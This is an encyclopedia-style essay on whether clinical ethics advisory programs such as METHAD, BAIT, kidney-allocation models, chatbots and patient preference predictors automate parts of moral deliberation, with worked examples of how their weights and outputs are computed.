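# Does algorithmic moral advice automate part of moral deliberation?

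## Advice, decision and the steps of moral deliberation

Algorithmic moral advice is the output of a computer program that helps people work out what they ought to do in an ethically difficult case but leaves the decision to them. Much of the research concerns hospitals. In 2006 Anderson, Anderson and Armen described a program for a single kind of dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a beneficial treatment. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents METHAD, a prototype that advises for or against a medical intervention across many kinds of case.

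Its makers call METHAD an advisory system, and Meier told the trade publisher Relias Media, in *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, that the team had not set out to build a clinical product that would replace human decision-making. Yet a later review, *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, calls the tool an "Algorithmic Advisory System" and says in the same sentence that it "seeks to automate moral decision making". Both descriptions could be true, because a program can leave the decision to people and still do some of the moral deliberation, which is the work of finding, weighing and testing the reasons in a case to settle what one ought to do. Whether it does any of that work, and how much, is disputed.

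In an invented case, a 71-year-old man has spent three weeks on a ventilator after a stroke. He cannot take part in the decision and left no written instructions. His daughter thinks he would want to go on, while two of the nurses think the treatment now mostly hurts him. The hospital team must decide whether to continue. A doctor enters the details into a program, which returns 0.36 on a scale from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). Under the convention that Meier and colleagues adopted, any score below 0.5 counts as advice not to intervene, so 0.36 is fairly mild advice to stop. The score is not a probability, and the team is free to continue the treatment.

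### The steps

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), reasoning is active or explicit thinking that aims at a well-supported answer to a well-defined question, and practical moral reasoning, when it succeeds, ends in an intention to act. The entry discusses the subject problem by problem and gives no procedure, but it is easy to draw a working list of steps from it and apply them to the man on the ventilator.

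1. Noticing that there is a moral question. Someone on the ward has to see that the next week of ventilation is more than a technical matter. Spotting this takes trained capacities and a range of emotional responses.
2. Describing the case. "Keeping him alive" and "dragging out his death" fit the same ventilator, and each description already leans one way.
3. Choosing which considerations count. His daughter's report of his wishes presumably does. The price of the bed might, or might not.
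4. Weighing them, for instance his likely wishes against his pain.
5. Reaching a verdict.
6. Testing the verdict against objections. Would the team say the same if he had no family, or if he were 40?
7. Acting, and answering for the act. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, treat responsibility as being in charge of answering for a decision, whether that means justifying it, amending it or bearing its consequences.

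Real deliberation moves back and forth among these steps. Testing a verdict may send the team back to redescribe the case, and no norm of good thinking requires a fixed order. The early steps are also easy to overlook because people tend to finish them before they would be said to be deliberating. The encyclopedia entry uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied Paris who asked him whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French. By the time he asked, the student had already picked out two claims on him that mattered and ignored countless others (the entry mentions the eating of French cheese). Even if Sartre had told him what to do, the student would have done a good part of the deliberation himself. The doctor who opens the program is in a similar position, because she has already noticed the question and does much of the describing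 when she fills in the form.

Algorithmic advice should also be compared with how people actually deliberate. People often can't defend their moral intuitions when asked, and the order of hypothetical cases can sway even professional philosophers. A tired team on a ward might go from step 1 to step 5 on a feeling. If so, a program that weighs the considerations does something the team would have skipped.

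"Weighing" has two senses here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* distinguishes the weighing a person does while deliberating (its example is a student choosing between philosophy and biology) from how reasons themselves weigh up from a standpoint such as morality. If the balance of reasons favours stopping and 0.36 reflects it accurately, the output is right about the weights in the second sense, but there may be no human being who has weighed anything in the first.

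### Four functions that a machine can take on

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. For moral deliberation, it helps to say instead that automating a step means having a machine do a part of the deliberation that the person would otherwise have done. Whether a program automates a step then depends on what this team would have done for this patient. With "formerly", any weighing program would count as automation, since ethics committees used to do all the weighing.

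Automation can also be divided into parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that designers can automate separately and to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. On the ward, acquiring information would mean pulling the man's scans and test results from his record, and analysing it would mean turning them into a prognosis. Selecting a decision would mean choosing to stop ventilation, which somebody would then carry out by switching off the ventilator.

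In the invented case, people do the first job, because the doctor types in the values by hand. The program does the second and, in producing 0.36, much of the third. The team does the fourth. Similarly, a car's route planner works out the route even though the driver drives the car. The team's freedom to overrule the program does affect the extent of the automation. A program that selects an option subject to a human veto automates selection less fully than one that allows no veto, but more fully than one that only lists the options.

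The four functions do not cover all seven steps. They begin once someone has a question and end with the act, so they leave out noticing and answering for the act, and testing has no obvious place among them. A scheme that Bellenguez and colleagues take from earlier work on decision systems fills the gap at the start. Its moderator supervises the process and, in a human setting, covers identifying a problem and turning it into a clear question. A generator then builds and compares possible solutions, and a decider chooses among them. Each part can be wholly human, wholly automatic or mixed.

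Their running example, planning delivery routes, includes the analyst who builds the route planner, whom the contrast between person and machine leaves out. Analysts usually minimise distance or time and rarely consider where the driver would like to stop for lunch. The dispatcher who receives a finished route therefore also receives a choice about which considerations count, which the analyst made long before, without having met the driver. Bellenguez and colleagues add that an algorithm's recommendations may replace all or part of the analysis without always making this explicit. In the ward case, step 3 may likewise have passed to the program's designers before the man had his stroke.

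The four functions help locate 0.36 among the tasks, but they don't predict how a team will behave once it has seen the number, which is an empirical question. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agreed with him that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

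### How much an output hands over

Programs that help with moral decisions produce different kinds of output. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, reviewed 44 publications and found five tools under discussion. Three predict what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, one assesses the risks of major surgery, and only METHAD gives a verdict for or against. METHAD was also the only one anyone had built, and only as a proof of concept, so much of the argument in those publications concerns programs that did not exist.

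Kinds of advice differ in how much of the deliberation a person hands over by accepting them. The table lists them roughly from least to most, with an invented example of each for the man on the ventilator.

| Output | What the program might show | What the team still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A question | What has he said in the past about living with severe disability? | Nearly everything, including finding the answer |
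| A fact | About one in five patients like him leave hospital alive | Choose and weigh the considerations, reach a verdict, test it |
| A predicted preference | He would probably have refused further ventilation | Decide how far his likely wish should settle the matter |
| A set of weights | His wishes count for twice as much as the medical benefit | Accept or change the weights, then apply them |
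| A recommendation | 0.36 | Test the verdict, act, answer for it |
| An argument | Stop, because the burden is certain and the benefit remote | Test the stated reasons, act, answer for it |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The predicted preference is formally a prediction about a fact, so it belongs with the survival figure. But where doctors and courts treat the patient's own wishes as close to decisive, a confident prediction of those wishes leaves little to weigh, and it can have much the same effect as a recommendation without containing a moral term. An argument automates more of the deliberation than a bare recommendation does, because the program supplies the reasons as well as the verdict. But it also gives the team reasons it can dispute, which 0.36 alone does not. A question can be loaded too, since asking the team whether it has considered how much he is suffering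 singles out that consideration and encourages the team to give it more weight.

Weights are perhaps the most interesting case, because people can correct them. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, imagine a committee that receives a recommendation along with the exact weights it gives to autonomy (respect for the patient's own choices) and beneficence (the patient's good). The committee may think that beneficence deserves more weight in this case, and it can then say why. The program has done some of the weighing, and as a result the committee does its own more openly. Stated weights could also be useful in allocating scarce organs. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, use kidney allocation as the test case for their method of building human morality into AI. People could argue about the weight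 given to age or time on the waiting list without having to decide about a particular patient.

### Deference and automation bias

If the team stops the ventilator only because the program returned 0.36, that is moral deference. Moral deference means accepting a moral judgement because of who or what gave it, without seeing the reasons for it oneself. Whether someone has deferred depends on what sustains their belief. If the doctor reads 0.36, rereads the notes and sees for herself that the treatment is doing the man more harm than good, the program prompted her belief but does not sustain it, so she has not deferred. She also has not deferred if she takes the number only as a sign that she may have made a mistake, and reopens the question.

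Deference is not always a fault. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses Karen Jones's case of Peter, a man who is sincerely opposed to sexism and racism but bad at recognising the less blatant forms. When women he knows call someone sexist, he sometimes cannot see their reasons, or cannot see those reasons as evidence. Jones thinks he should have been willing to accept their judgement anyway. Many philosophers still feel that something is wrong with taking moral conclusions on trust, though not with taking a weather report on trust, and they disagree about why. On the ward, relying on a survival estimate is therefore a different act from relying on 0.36, even if one program produces both and is equally reliable at each.

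Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. It differs from deference, though the two often occur together. It can affect a drug dose as easily as a moral verdict, and it is by definition a failing, whereas deference to a source with a good record might be sensible. A doctor who checks the program's record on similar cases, finds it good, and then follows the figure of 0.36 without understanding the reasons has deferred but need not have shown automation bias.

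### Three questions to keep apart

People who argue about moral advice from machines often treat three questions as one: whether a machine has automated a step of deliberation, whether that is bad, and who made the decision. The ward case shows that the answers can vary independently.

Suppose the team sees 0.36, argues for an hour, talks to the daughter again and keeps the ventilator on. The program did some weighing, but so did the team, and nobody skipped a step because of the program, so on the definition above it automated nothing. Now suppose a single doctor, at three in the morning with no committee to call, follows the number without weighing the case herself. The program has then automated the weighing. Whether that is bad remains open. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues doubt that a program trained on committees' verdicts could do better than the committees, but they allow that it could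 still improve decisions when there isn't enough time or resources for a proper consultation. Among the reasons Benzinger and colleagues collected is the worry that clinicians who rely on such tools will get less practice with hard cases and so develop less ethical sensitivity. Someone could accept both points and still want the program used only at night.

Software can decide a case without giving moral advice. Suppose a hospital rule ends ventilation whenever a program predicts a chance of survival below 5%, and the doctor's signature is a formality. The program contains no moral theory and recommends nothing, but its prediction settles what happens to the patient. Even an explicit recommendation, such as 0.36, can leave the decision open if the team treats it as one opinion among several. The wording on the screen doesn't show whether the output decides the case, so philosophers and lawmakers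 have had to look for tests that do.

There are three positions in this debate. The first is that advice leaves moral deliberation to people, as long as they are free to reject it and must answer for what they do. The second is that the reasons behind a recommendation have already been chosen and weighed, so anyone who follows it has let a machine do part of the deliberating, regardless of who formally decides. The third is that the answer depends on the kind of output, because a verdict tends to replace a person's thinking, while a question or a challenge can prompt it.

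## How a machine turns a case into a moral recommendation

The three positions differ on what happens between the doctor filling in the form and getting a number back. METHAD computes that number from the form by simple arithmetic, which a small example can illustrate.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen's 2006 program, MedEthEx, used general rules that they had extracted from a few worked examples with logic programming. The program advised staff either to accept a competent patient's refusal or to challenge it, and a later version also covered reminding patients to take their medication. Rules have the advantage that anyone can read them. A rule might be, for example, that doctors should follow the wishes of any adult who is fully capable of consent. But Meier and colleagues used graded quantities instead, because they thought that true-or-false rules were poorly suited to the grey areas of clinical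 ethics and that a list covering every combination of factors would become long and convoluted.

### From the form to the number

METHAD follows the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in 1979 in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: beneficence, non-maleficence (not doing harm), respect for autonomy, and justice. The prototype leaves out justice. Medical staff enter 20 values, together with the patient if possible. The first few describe the patient's present state and what would probably happen without the treatment. The next few describe how much the treatment might lengthen or improve the patient's life, and how likely that is. The following ones cover the possible harms to the length and quality of the patient's life, and the patient's willingness to risk them. A slider records whether the patient would rather have a longer life or a better one.

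The questions on autonomy offer four grades of decision-making capacity, from "not capable" to "fully capable". For patients who have lost capacity, staff rate how closely a written directive fits the present decision and how well a relative knows the patient's wishes.

Several of these entries are judgements. Meier and colleagues point out that people without a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. Coin and Dubljević (2022) object in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* that the result will therefore vary with who enters the case.

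The values go into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes joined by 54 links. Each node stands for a fact about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, a principle, such as autonomy, or the output. Since the principles and the output have their own nodes, some of the 20 answers presumably combine before they enter the map. Each link has a positive or negative weight. For example, more capacity raises the value of the autonomy node, and a loss in quality of life lowers the value of the non-maleficence node. At each step, the map updates every node that receives links by multiplying each incoming value by the weight of its link, adding the results and putting the sum through an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The calculation repeats until the values settle, and the value of the output node is the recommendation.

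Here is an invented case on a much smaller map. A woman refuses an operation that would very probably save her life. The benefit of operating has a value of 0.9. Her refusal has its own node, which receives two facts: she is fully capable of deciding (value 1, weight 0.8) and she is an adult (value 1, weight 0.4). The S-shaped function is a common one, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), for which f(0) is exactly 0.5. The refusal node therefore takes the value f(1.2), or about 0.77. The benefit raises the output with a weight of 1.5 and the refusal lowers it with a weight of −2.5:

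f(0.9 × 1.5 − 0.77 × 2.5) = f(1.35 − 1.925) = f(−0.575) ≈ 0.36

The machine advises against operating. Its figure happens to be the same as for the man on the ventilator, who could not refuse anything, so readers cannot tell from the number alone what kind of case produced it.

If the refusal instead has a weight of −1.5, the sum becomes 1.35 − 1.155 = 0.195 and the output is about 0.55, which is advice to operate on a competent woman who has said no. The verdict changes at a weight of about −1.75. The facts about the woman are the same in both calculations, so given what the doctor entered, the weight determined the verdict before anyone read it.

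The entries can also change the advice. With the refusal weighted at −1.5, a second doctor who rates the benefit at 0.7 rather than 0.9 gets a score of 0.47 and the opposite advice. If the refusal is weighted at −2.5, even the maximum benefit of 1 gives only about 0.40, so the doctor's estimate of the benefit cannot change the advice. The weights therefore also determine how much the judgement of the person filling in the form counts.

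The repeated steps can look like a change of mind. In the small map, the benefit is one link away from the output, while the facts about the woman's capacity are two links away. If the refusal node starts at zero, the output after the first step is f(1.35), about 0.79, which is strong advice to operate. After the second step, the refusal affects the output, which drops to 0.36 and stays there. Meier and colleagues plot a similar case, in which the output spikes because of the medical benefit and then falls to advice against treatment. They describe the program as "figuring in" the patient's capacity. In the small map, at least, the order in which the benefit and the capacity facts affect the output depends only on how many links away they are.

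### Where the weights come from

The team set METHAD's weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, rather than by hand. The algorithm starts with a pool of random guesses, each a complete set of weights. It runs the training cases through every set and finds those whose outputs come closest to the training labels, which are the answers that the designers have the system treat as correct for those cases. It then combines the best sets to produce the next generation, and occasional random mutations add variety. The search stops when performance is good enough or has stopped improving. If the label for the woman above is close to 0, a set that weights her refusal at −2.5 will beat an otherwise identical set that weights it at −1.5.

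The machine's recommendations therefore depend on the labels. Meier and colleagues rejected court judgments as a source of labels because judgments depend partly on matters irrelevant to medical ethics, and they rejected public surveys because a survey can't convey the detail of a clinical case. They used cases that clinical ethics committees had reviewed, and took them from published collections rather than from their own hospital to reduce the influence of regional habits.

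The books often suggested a preferred solution. Where they didn't, the ethics team at the researchers' institute labeled the case with the decision it thought a committee would most likely take. That decision may not be the right one, and whether committee verdicts can serve as a standard of correctness is disputed. To enlarge the small collection, the team also added copies of cases with a single value changed, so that the algorithm could learn which factor made the difference. Someone had to label each copy too, judging whether the change should alter the verdict.

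At first, training on the labels did not produce acceptable advice. When competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment (the textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion), the outputs were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels, which biased the program towards treating people against their will. In many of the training cases, a good chance of a much longer life with few side effects had coincided with a strong recommendation to treat. The algorithm had not learned that a refusal can override these benefits. Most ethicists think it does so even when the patient will certainly die, and a sum of weighted factors is an awkward way to represent a consideration that is supposed to prevail however strong the opposing factors are.

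The team added more case variations in which autonomy was the deciding factor. In the small example, this is like moving the weight of the refusal from −1.5 towards −2.5, except that the team changed the cases instead of changing the weight directly. They could see that the advice was wrong because ethicists largely agree about competent refusals. A similar error on a question that divides ethicists would have been much harder to spot, and it isn't obvious what correcting it would have meant.

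### What the form leaves out

Justice, the fourth principle, requires a fair distribution of healthcare resources, but people disagree about what is fair. Libertarians stress individual freedom, communitarians the good of the group, egalitarians equal access and utilitarians the greatest total well-being. Health systems differ along similar lines. Britain's National Health Service gives a large role to the years of good-quality life that a treatment adds, while American healthcare has traditionally left people to protect their own health. Meier and colleagues did not want to build one country's politics into a pilot study, so METHAD considers only the individual patient. The price of the bed therefore could not affect the score in the ventilator case, and the user has to decide whether a treatment costs too much.

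A missing field can also distort the weights of the fields that remain. Meier and colleagues give the example of a form with no field for recording that a treatment lowers quality of life. The program would learn to recommend any treatment that the patient consents to and that extends life long enough, even if the added time is a year of excruciating pain.

Coin and Dubljević argue that the design as a whole leans towards intervention because it in effect counts outcomes twice, as benefits and as harms, leaves out fairness, and uses a scale with no neutral midpoint. An output of exactly 0.5 does count as approval, but exact ties must be rare, so that rule alone can't do much harm. It seems more important that 0.49 and 0.51 produce opposite advice even though both mean that the case is close. Meier and colleagues had already argued that showing users the score, and not just a yes or no, alerts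 them to borderline cases. The early trouble with refusals did lean towards intervention, but the published error figures measure only the size of the errors, so they can't show whether that lean persisted.

Coin and Dubljević prefer their own Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which rates the person acting, the act and its results separately, and assigns a zero where information is missing. But they are exploring whether a machine could make moral decisions itself, not just advise on them, and they would begin with cases in which all three ratings agree.

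### How well METHAD matched its labels

The team evaluated the program on 69 cases using three-fold cross-validation. They trained it on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this for three different splits. Because the genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten models on each split and averaged the results. The program's verdicts matched the labels in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases.

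Some gap is normal with so little data. Each split left about 46 cases for training, fewer than the 54 links whose weights the algorithm had to set. Agreement in testing also varied widely by type of case. It was 92% for patients' refusals, 83% for withholding or withdrawing treatment, 60% for requests for futile treatment or its provision, and 27% for mental health. The last two figures are shaky because they come from only nine and three cases, and the one for futile treatment has a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

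The distance between the program's output and the label may matter more to a doctor looking at a single number. In testing, that distance averaged 0.23. The man on the ventilator got 0.36, only 0.14 below the line between stopping and continuing, so an average error could have put him on the wrong side of that line. "Wrong" here means only that the program disagreed with the label.

Meier and colleagues said their 2022 prototype would need hundreds more cases. They suggested using such systems to train medical students, or to give families informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee. Meier, Hein and colleagues' web page for the project, *METHAD*, lists a technical follow-up paper, 26 published commentaries and a reply to some of them. In a 2023 conference paper, *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, Meier and Hein still called the work a "first feasibility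 study". A different kind of program has since come closer to use with real patients.

### BAIT: what share of the experts would operate?

Behavioural artificial intelligence technology, or BAIT, comes from the Dutch company Councyl. One version deals with necrotizing enterocolitis, a severe bowel disease of very premature babies. When other treatment fails, doctors and parents must choose between comfort care, in which the baby dies, and surgery, which many babies do not survive and which leaves many survivors with lasting disabilities.

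Van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues (2023) describe how they built BAIT in *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*. Two neonatologists and two paediatric surgeons chose 14 factors that might matter. The researchers then invited 109 Dutch specialists to recommend surgery or comfort care for 35 hypothetical babies, each described by those factors, and 62 took part. BAIT therefore models the choices experts made in an experiment, not their past decisions about real patients.

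A statistical model then estimated the weight of each factor in those choices. The brain ultrasound had the greatest influence. Each step up in prognosis, from poor to intermediate or from intermediate to good, multiplied the odds of a recommendation to operate by about four. Parental preferences counted too, but the parents' estimated ability to care for a disabled child had no statistically significant effect.

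BAIT's mathematics is close to METHAD's. *The Human in Command* (Yildiz, 2021), a master's thesis written with Councyl, gives the formula. Each option gets a score, which is a weighted sum of its features. With two options, the probability of choosing one is the S-shaped function used above, applied to the difference between their scores. But METHAD's 0.36 is a strength of recommendation, whereas an output of 0.36 from BAIT would be a prediction that about 36% of the experts would advise surgery.

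Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn a percentage into advice. *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* (Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues, 2025) tested BAIT on 40 babies from a hospital in Groningen, half of whom had had surgery and half comfort care. Four senior doctors there entered the details from the records. A version built from the choices of 17 Groningen experts matched the treatment given in 85% of cases, using a cut-off of 76%. The national version, built from the choices of all 62 experts, matched it in 80%, using a cut-off of 89%. The researchers chose these cut-offs after seeing how the same 40 babies scored, at the point where each version did equally well on both groups, so the accuracy may well be lower on new patients.

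The cut-offs are surprisingly high. For the babies who received comfort care, the national model's median estimate was that 67.5% of experts would operate, and its estimate was above 56% for about three quarters of these babies. If a simple majority of experts had counted as advice to operate, the program would have advised surgery for most of the babies whom the doctors let die. Experts may be more willing to operate on a hypothetical baby than on a real one. The choice of cut-off can reverse the advice, just as the weight given to the refusal did in the METHAD example.

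Yildiz places BAIT between levels four and seven on a ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed. At level four the system suggests one option, and at level seven it acts and then informs the person. Yildiz writes that even within this range users can "get rid of the conventional think process" and need only assess the suggestion, with a shallow understanding of the inputs.

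### Kidneys: a model of the surgeon's own judgement

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg begin with a hospital waking a transplant surgeon at three in the morning. A donor has died in a car crash, and the surgeon has a few minutes to choose which patient gets the kidney. They plan to predict what he would say if he were rested, informed and unbiased.

Researchers would first ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should affect the choice and which should not. They would then edit the list, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the result with new participants. In preliminary surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, and that race, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants.

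The next step is to find how much weight each feature carries. People seem to be better at naming relevant features than at weighting them, so participants choose between pairs of patients in which some features favor one patient and some favor the other, or they opt to flip a coin. Machine learning then fits a model to each participant's choices. Finally, the researchers try to correct the model for errors in those choices. If people change their answers when they get more information that they consider relevant, the model should predict the informed answer. The researchers could detect confusion by varying how many features people have to compare at once.

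Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't expect that simply adding up separate factors will be enough. Having five children might count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. They hope that machine learning can capture some of these interactions. In 2021 all this was a research plan with some early data. The corrections also raise a difficult question, because deciding which influences are errors already involves a moral judgement about what should count.

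The surgeon would use the program differently from someone who consults METHAD. He first forms his own view, and then the program gives a prediction based on his answers to hundreds of earlier conflicts. He can be more confident if the two agree, but if they disagree, he has a reason to think again or, if time allows, to consult the ethics committee.

### General chatbots

A doctor can also describe the case to a chatbot and ask what to do. Nobody has to draw up a list of factors in advance, and the answer comes with reasons in ordinary language. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) built their evaluation of these systems around patient autonomy. They note that autonomy often takes precedence when principles conflict, and it is the principle METHAD had at first underweighted.

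Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave 60 short dilemmas to five language models, three times each, and asked for a yes or no answer to a proposed action. Any two models gave the same answer about 79% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The four larger models answered yes 39% to 44% of the time, but the smallest, Llama-3-8B, did so only 17% of the time. A doctor's choice of chatbot could therefore change the advice she gets, most clearly if she chose the smallest model.

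The models were fairly consistent with themselves, each giving the same answer all three times on 85% to 100% of the dilemmas. Consistent advice can still be bad, and the study had no answer key to show which model advised best. The dilemmas also had very little detail, with a median length of 18 words, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers asked for the answer first and the reason last, so the stated reason may have been composed to fit the answer rather than to describe the process that produced it. In METHAD, anyone can look up the weight of a refusal, at least in principle. A chatbot's user can dispute its reasons but has no comparable number to inspect.

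### Who does which step

The table shows who carries out the steps of deliberation in each design. For the kidney method, it shows the method as planned, and for the chatbot, it shows the case where the user asks for a verdict.

| Design | Designers | Training data | Person entering the case | Reader of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METHAD | Choose the considerations; supply some labels; set the 0.5 line; test early verdicts | Fix the weights, through textbook and committee cases | Notices the question; describes the case in 20 values | Tests the verdict; acts; answers for it |
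| BAIT | Choose 14 considerations with four specialists; may set a cut-off | Fix the weights, through 62 experts' choices about invented babies | Notices the question; rates the baby on each factor | Turns the percentage into a verdict if there is no cut-off; tests it; acts; answers for it |
| Kidney method | Edit the considerations; decide what counts as an error | Supply most of the considerations, through surveys; fix the weights, through the surgeon's earlier choices | Notices the question; describes the patients | Reaches a verdict first; tests it against the prediction; acts; answers for it |
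| Chatbot | Shape considerations and weights indirectly, by how they train the model | Supply considerations and weights, without listing either | Notices the question; describes the case in words | Tests the verdict and the stated reasons; acts; answers for it |

In practice the same doctor may well fill the last two columns. Of the four designs, only the kidney method requires the doctor to weigh this patient's considerations against one another before seeing an output, because the surgeon forms a view first. The program weighs the considerations for the individual patient, using weights that come from other people's judgements or, in the kidney method, from the surgeon's own earlier ones. A doctor using METHAD, BAIT or a chatbot can still weigh them herself when she tests the verdict, but the design doesn't require her to.

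## The view that advice leaves the deliberating to people

Someone can accept that METHAD weighs considerations and still hold that it leaves the deliberating to people. On this view, a machine's output is one more thing for the person in charge to consider, just as a pathologist's reading of a biopsy informs a decision about surgery that someone else makes. Makins (2024) defends this view in *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide* for a simpler case than METHAD's, a program that predicts what a patient would have wanted.

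### Patient preference predictors

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) opens with S, a 26-year-old married woman who has a cardiac arrest at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She made no advance directive, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

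Under the usual standard for such decisions, substituted judgement, whoever decides for the patient should choose as she would have chosen. A patient preference predictor would help by estimating her choice from data about other people. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice*, trace the idea to 2007, but Annette Rid and David Wendler usually get the credit because they formally proposed it in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of people which treatments they would want in various imagined illnesses, and record their age, education, religion and other characteristics. A statistical model would then estimate how likely someone like S would be to want the feeding to continue. As late as October 2025, *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) reported no successful use of these algorithms in clinical practice.

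Makins thinks that much of the philosophical disagreement about predictors comes from confusing prediction with decision-making. He argues that three prominent objections count only against letting a predictor settle the choice by itself, and that they support using one to give a human decision-maker evidence about the patient's preferences.

A common objection to these tools, based on autonomy, might support using them for advice. The objection is that decisions should reflect the individual patient's own values, which *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) contrasts with broad correlations based on race, age or socioeconomic status. A hospital would be open to this objection if it stopped feeding S because most women of her age and education say they would want that. Her husband is much less open to it if he treats the same figure as a clue, because he is trying to find out what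 she valued, as the objection requires, and the figure may have some bearing on that. This distinction won't satisfy someone who thinks facts about strangers are the wrong kind of evidence about S, whoever uses them.

### How an output works as evidence

Suppose that the daughter of the man on the ventilator is 60% confident that he would accept further treatment. A predictor that is right 75% of the time, whichever the patient prefers, returns "refuse". Her confidence should then fall to one third. Imagine 100 patients whose relatives have equally good grounds for being 60% confident. Sixty would accept and 40 would refuse. The predictor wrongly returns "refuse" for 15 of the 60 and correctly returns it for 30 of the 40, so 15 of the 45 patients with that output would accept.

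If she had been 90% confident, perhaps because they had talked about ventilators the month before, the same output should have lowered her confidence only to 75%. An output of "refuse" from this predictor divides the odds of acceptance by three, from 3:2 to 1:2 in the first case and from 9:1 to 3:1 in the second. Anyone who starts out more than 75% confident will still think acceptance more likely than refusal. How much the output should change her belief therefore depends on what she already knows about her father, and the program can't supply that knowledge. Experiments would have to show whether real relatives revise their beliefs in anything like this way.

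She can be one third confident and still not know what to do. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgement into a counterfactual question, about what the patient would have decided, and a normative claim, that the ethical choice is the one the patient would have made. The predictor addresses only the counterfactual question. Even if everyone agrees completely about the prediction, the daughter might think that a one-in-three chance that he wants to live justifies another week, since the team can stop the ventilator later but may not be able to reverse that decision. One of the nurses might answer that this chance does not justify a week of pain he would probably have refused.

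### Personalised predictors and the people who know the patient

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a newer design that tries to meet the complaint about group statistics. Their "P4" would be a large language model that developers train further on material from or about the individual patient, such as emails, interviews and health records. It could also offer reasons. In one example, it cites an email that the patient, John, sent Jack in 1990, after a stroke had left Jack's father unable to communicate. John wrote that this saddened him and that he would not want doctors to prolong his own life in that condition. Earp and colleagues regard this as a relevant reason, which people should judge against everything else they know about John.

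The email can also make the arithmetic above go wrong. If Jack is deciding and already believes, based on the email, that John would refuse, then an output based on the same email gives him almost no new information. If he revises his confidence as though the output were independent evidence, he counts the email twice. A predictor built on surveys of strangers is less likely to cause this problem. The personal detail that makes using the P4 more respectful of John can therefore also make it less useful to his closest friend.

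Nobody had fully built and tested the P4 when Earp and colleagues wrote. They cite a prototype that uses somewhat different methods, built by a team that includes two of the P4's critics, Starke and Jox. Its mean accuracy was up to 70.6%, which its developers describe as equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates (the people who decide on a patient's behalf). For her calculation, the daughter needs to know how often the predictor is right about people who would refuse, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. If 70% of patients would accept a treatment, a program that returned "accept" for everyone would be right 70% of the time but would give her no evidence.

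Accuracy also matters more for some uses than for others. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argued that a P4 should clearly outperform surrogates if hospitals want to use it to question surrogates' judgement or resolve disputes among them, which is what S's family would need it for. But if a patient has no family, even a mediocre prediction gives the doctors some information about preferences they would otherwise know nothing about.

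In 2025, Cordeiro and Kirjanenko argued for keeping human surrogates. They said that people who know a patient intimately can sometimes understand the patient's values better than the program could, and that doctors who rely on its output while leaving the family out may become more paternalistic. They also want to include close friends and support workers in the conversation. Other critics worry that relatives will be included but will find it hard to disagree with the program. Rahimzadeh expects relatives to feel that they have to prove their case against it. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues think a direct, quantitative answer will be psychologically difficult to resist when the choice is so painful.

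Earp and colleagues reply that the output should be "another source of evidence", and that hospital policies should keep human surrogates responsible. Families could decline to look at it, although using it would be the default if the patient was known to have wanted that. They add that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors. A conflicting prediction might help a daughter notice that she is arguing from her own grief or worry about money rather than from what her father would have wanted.

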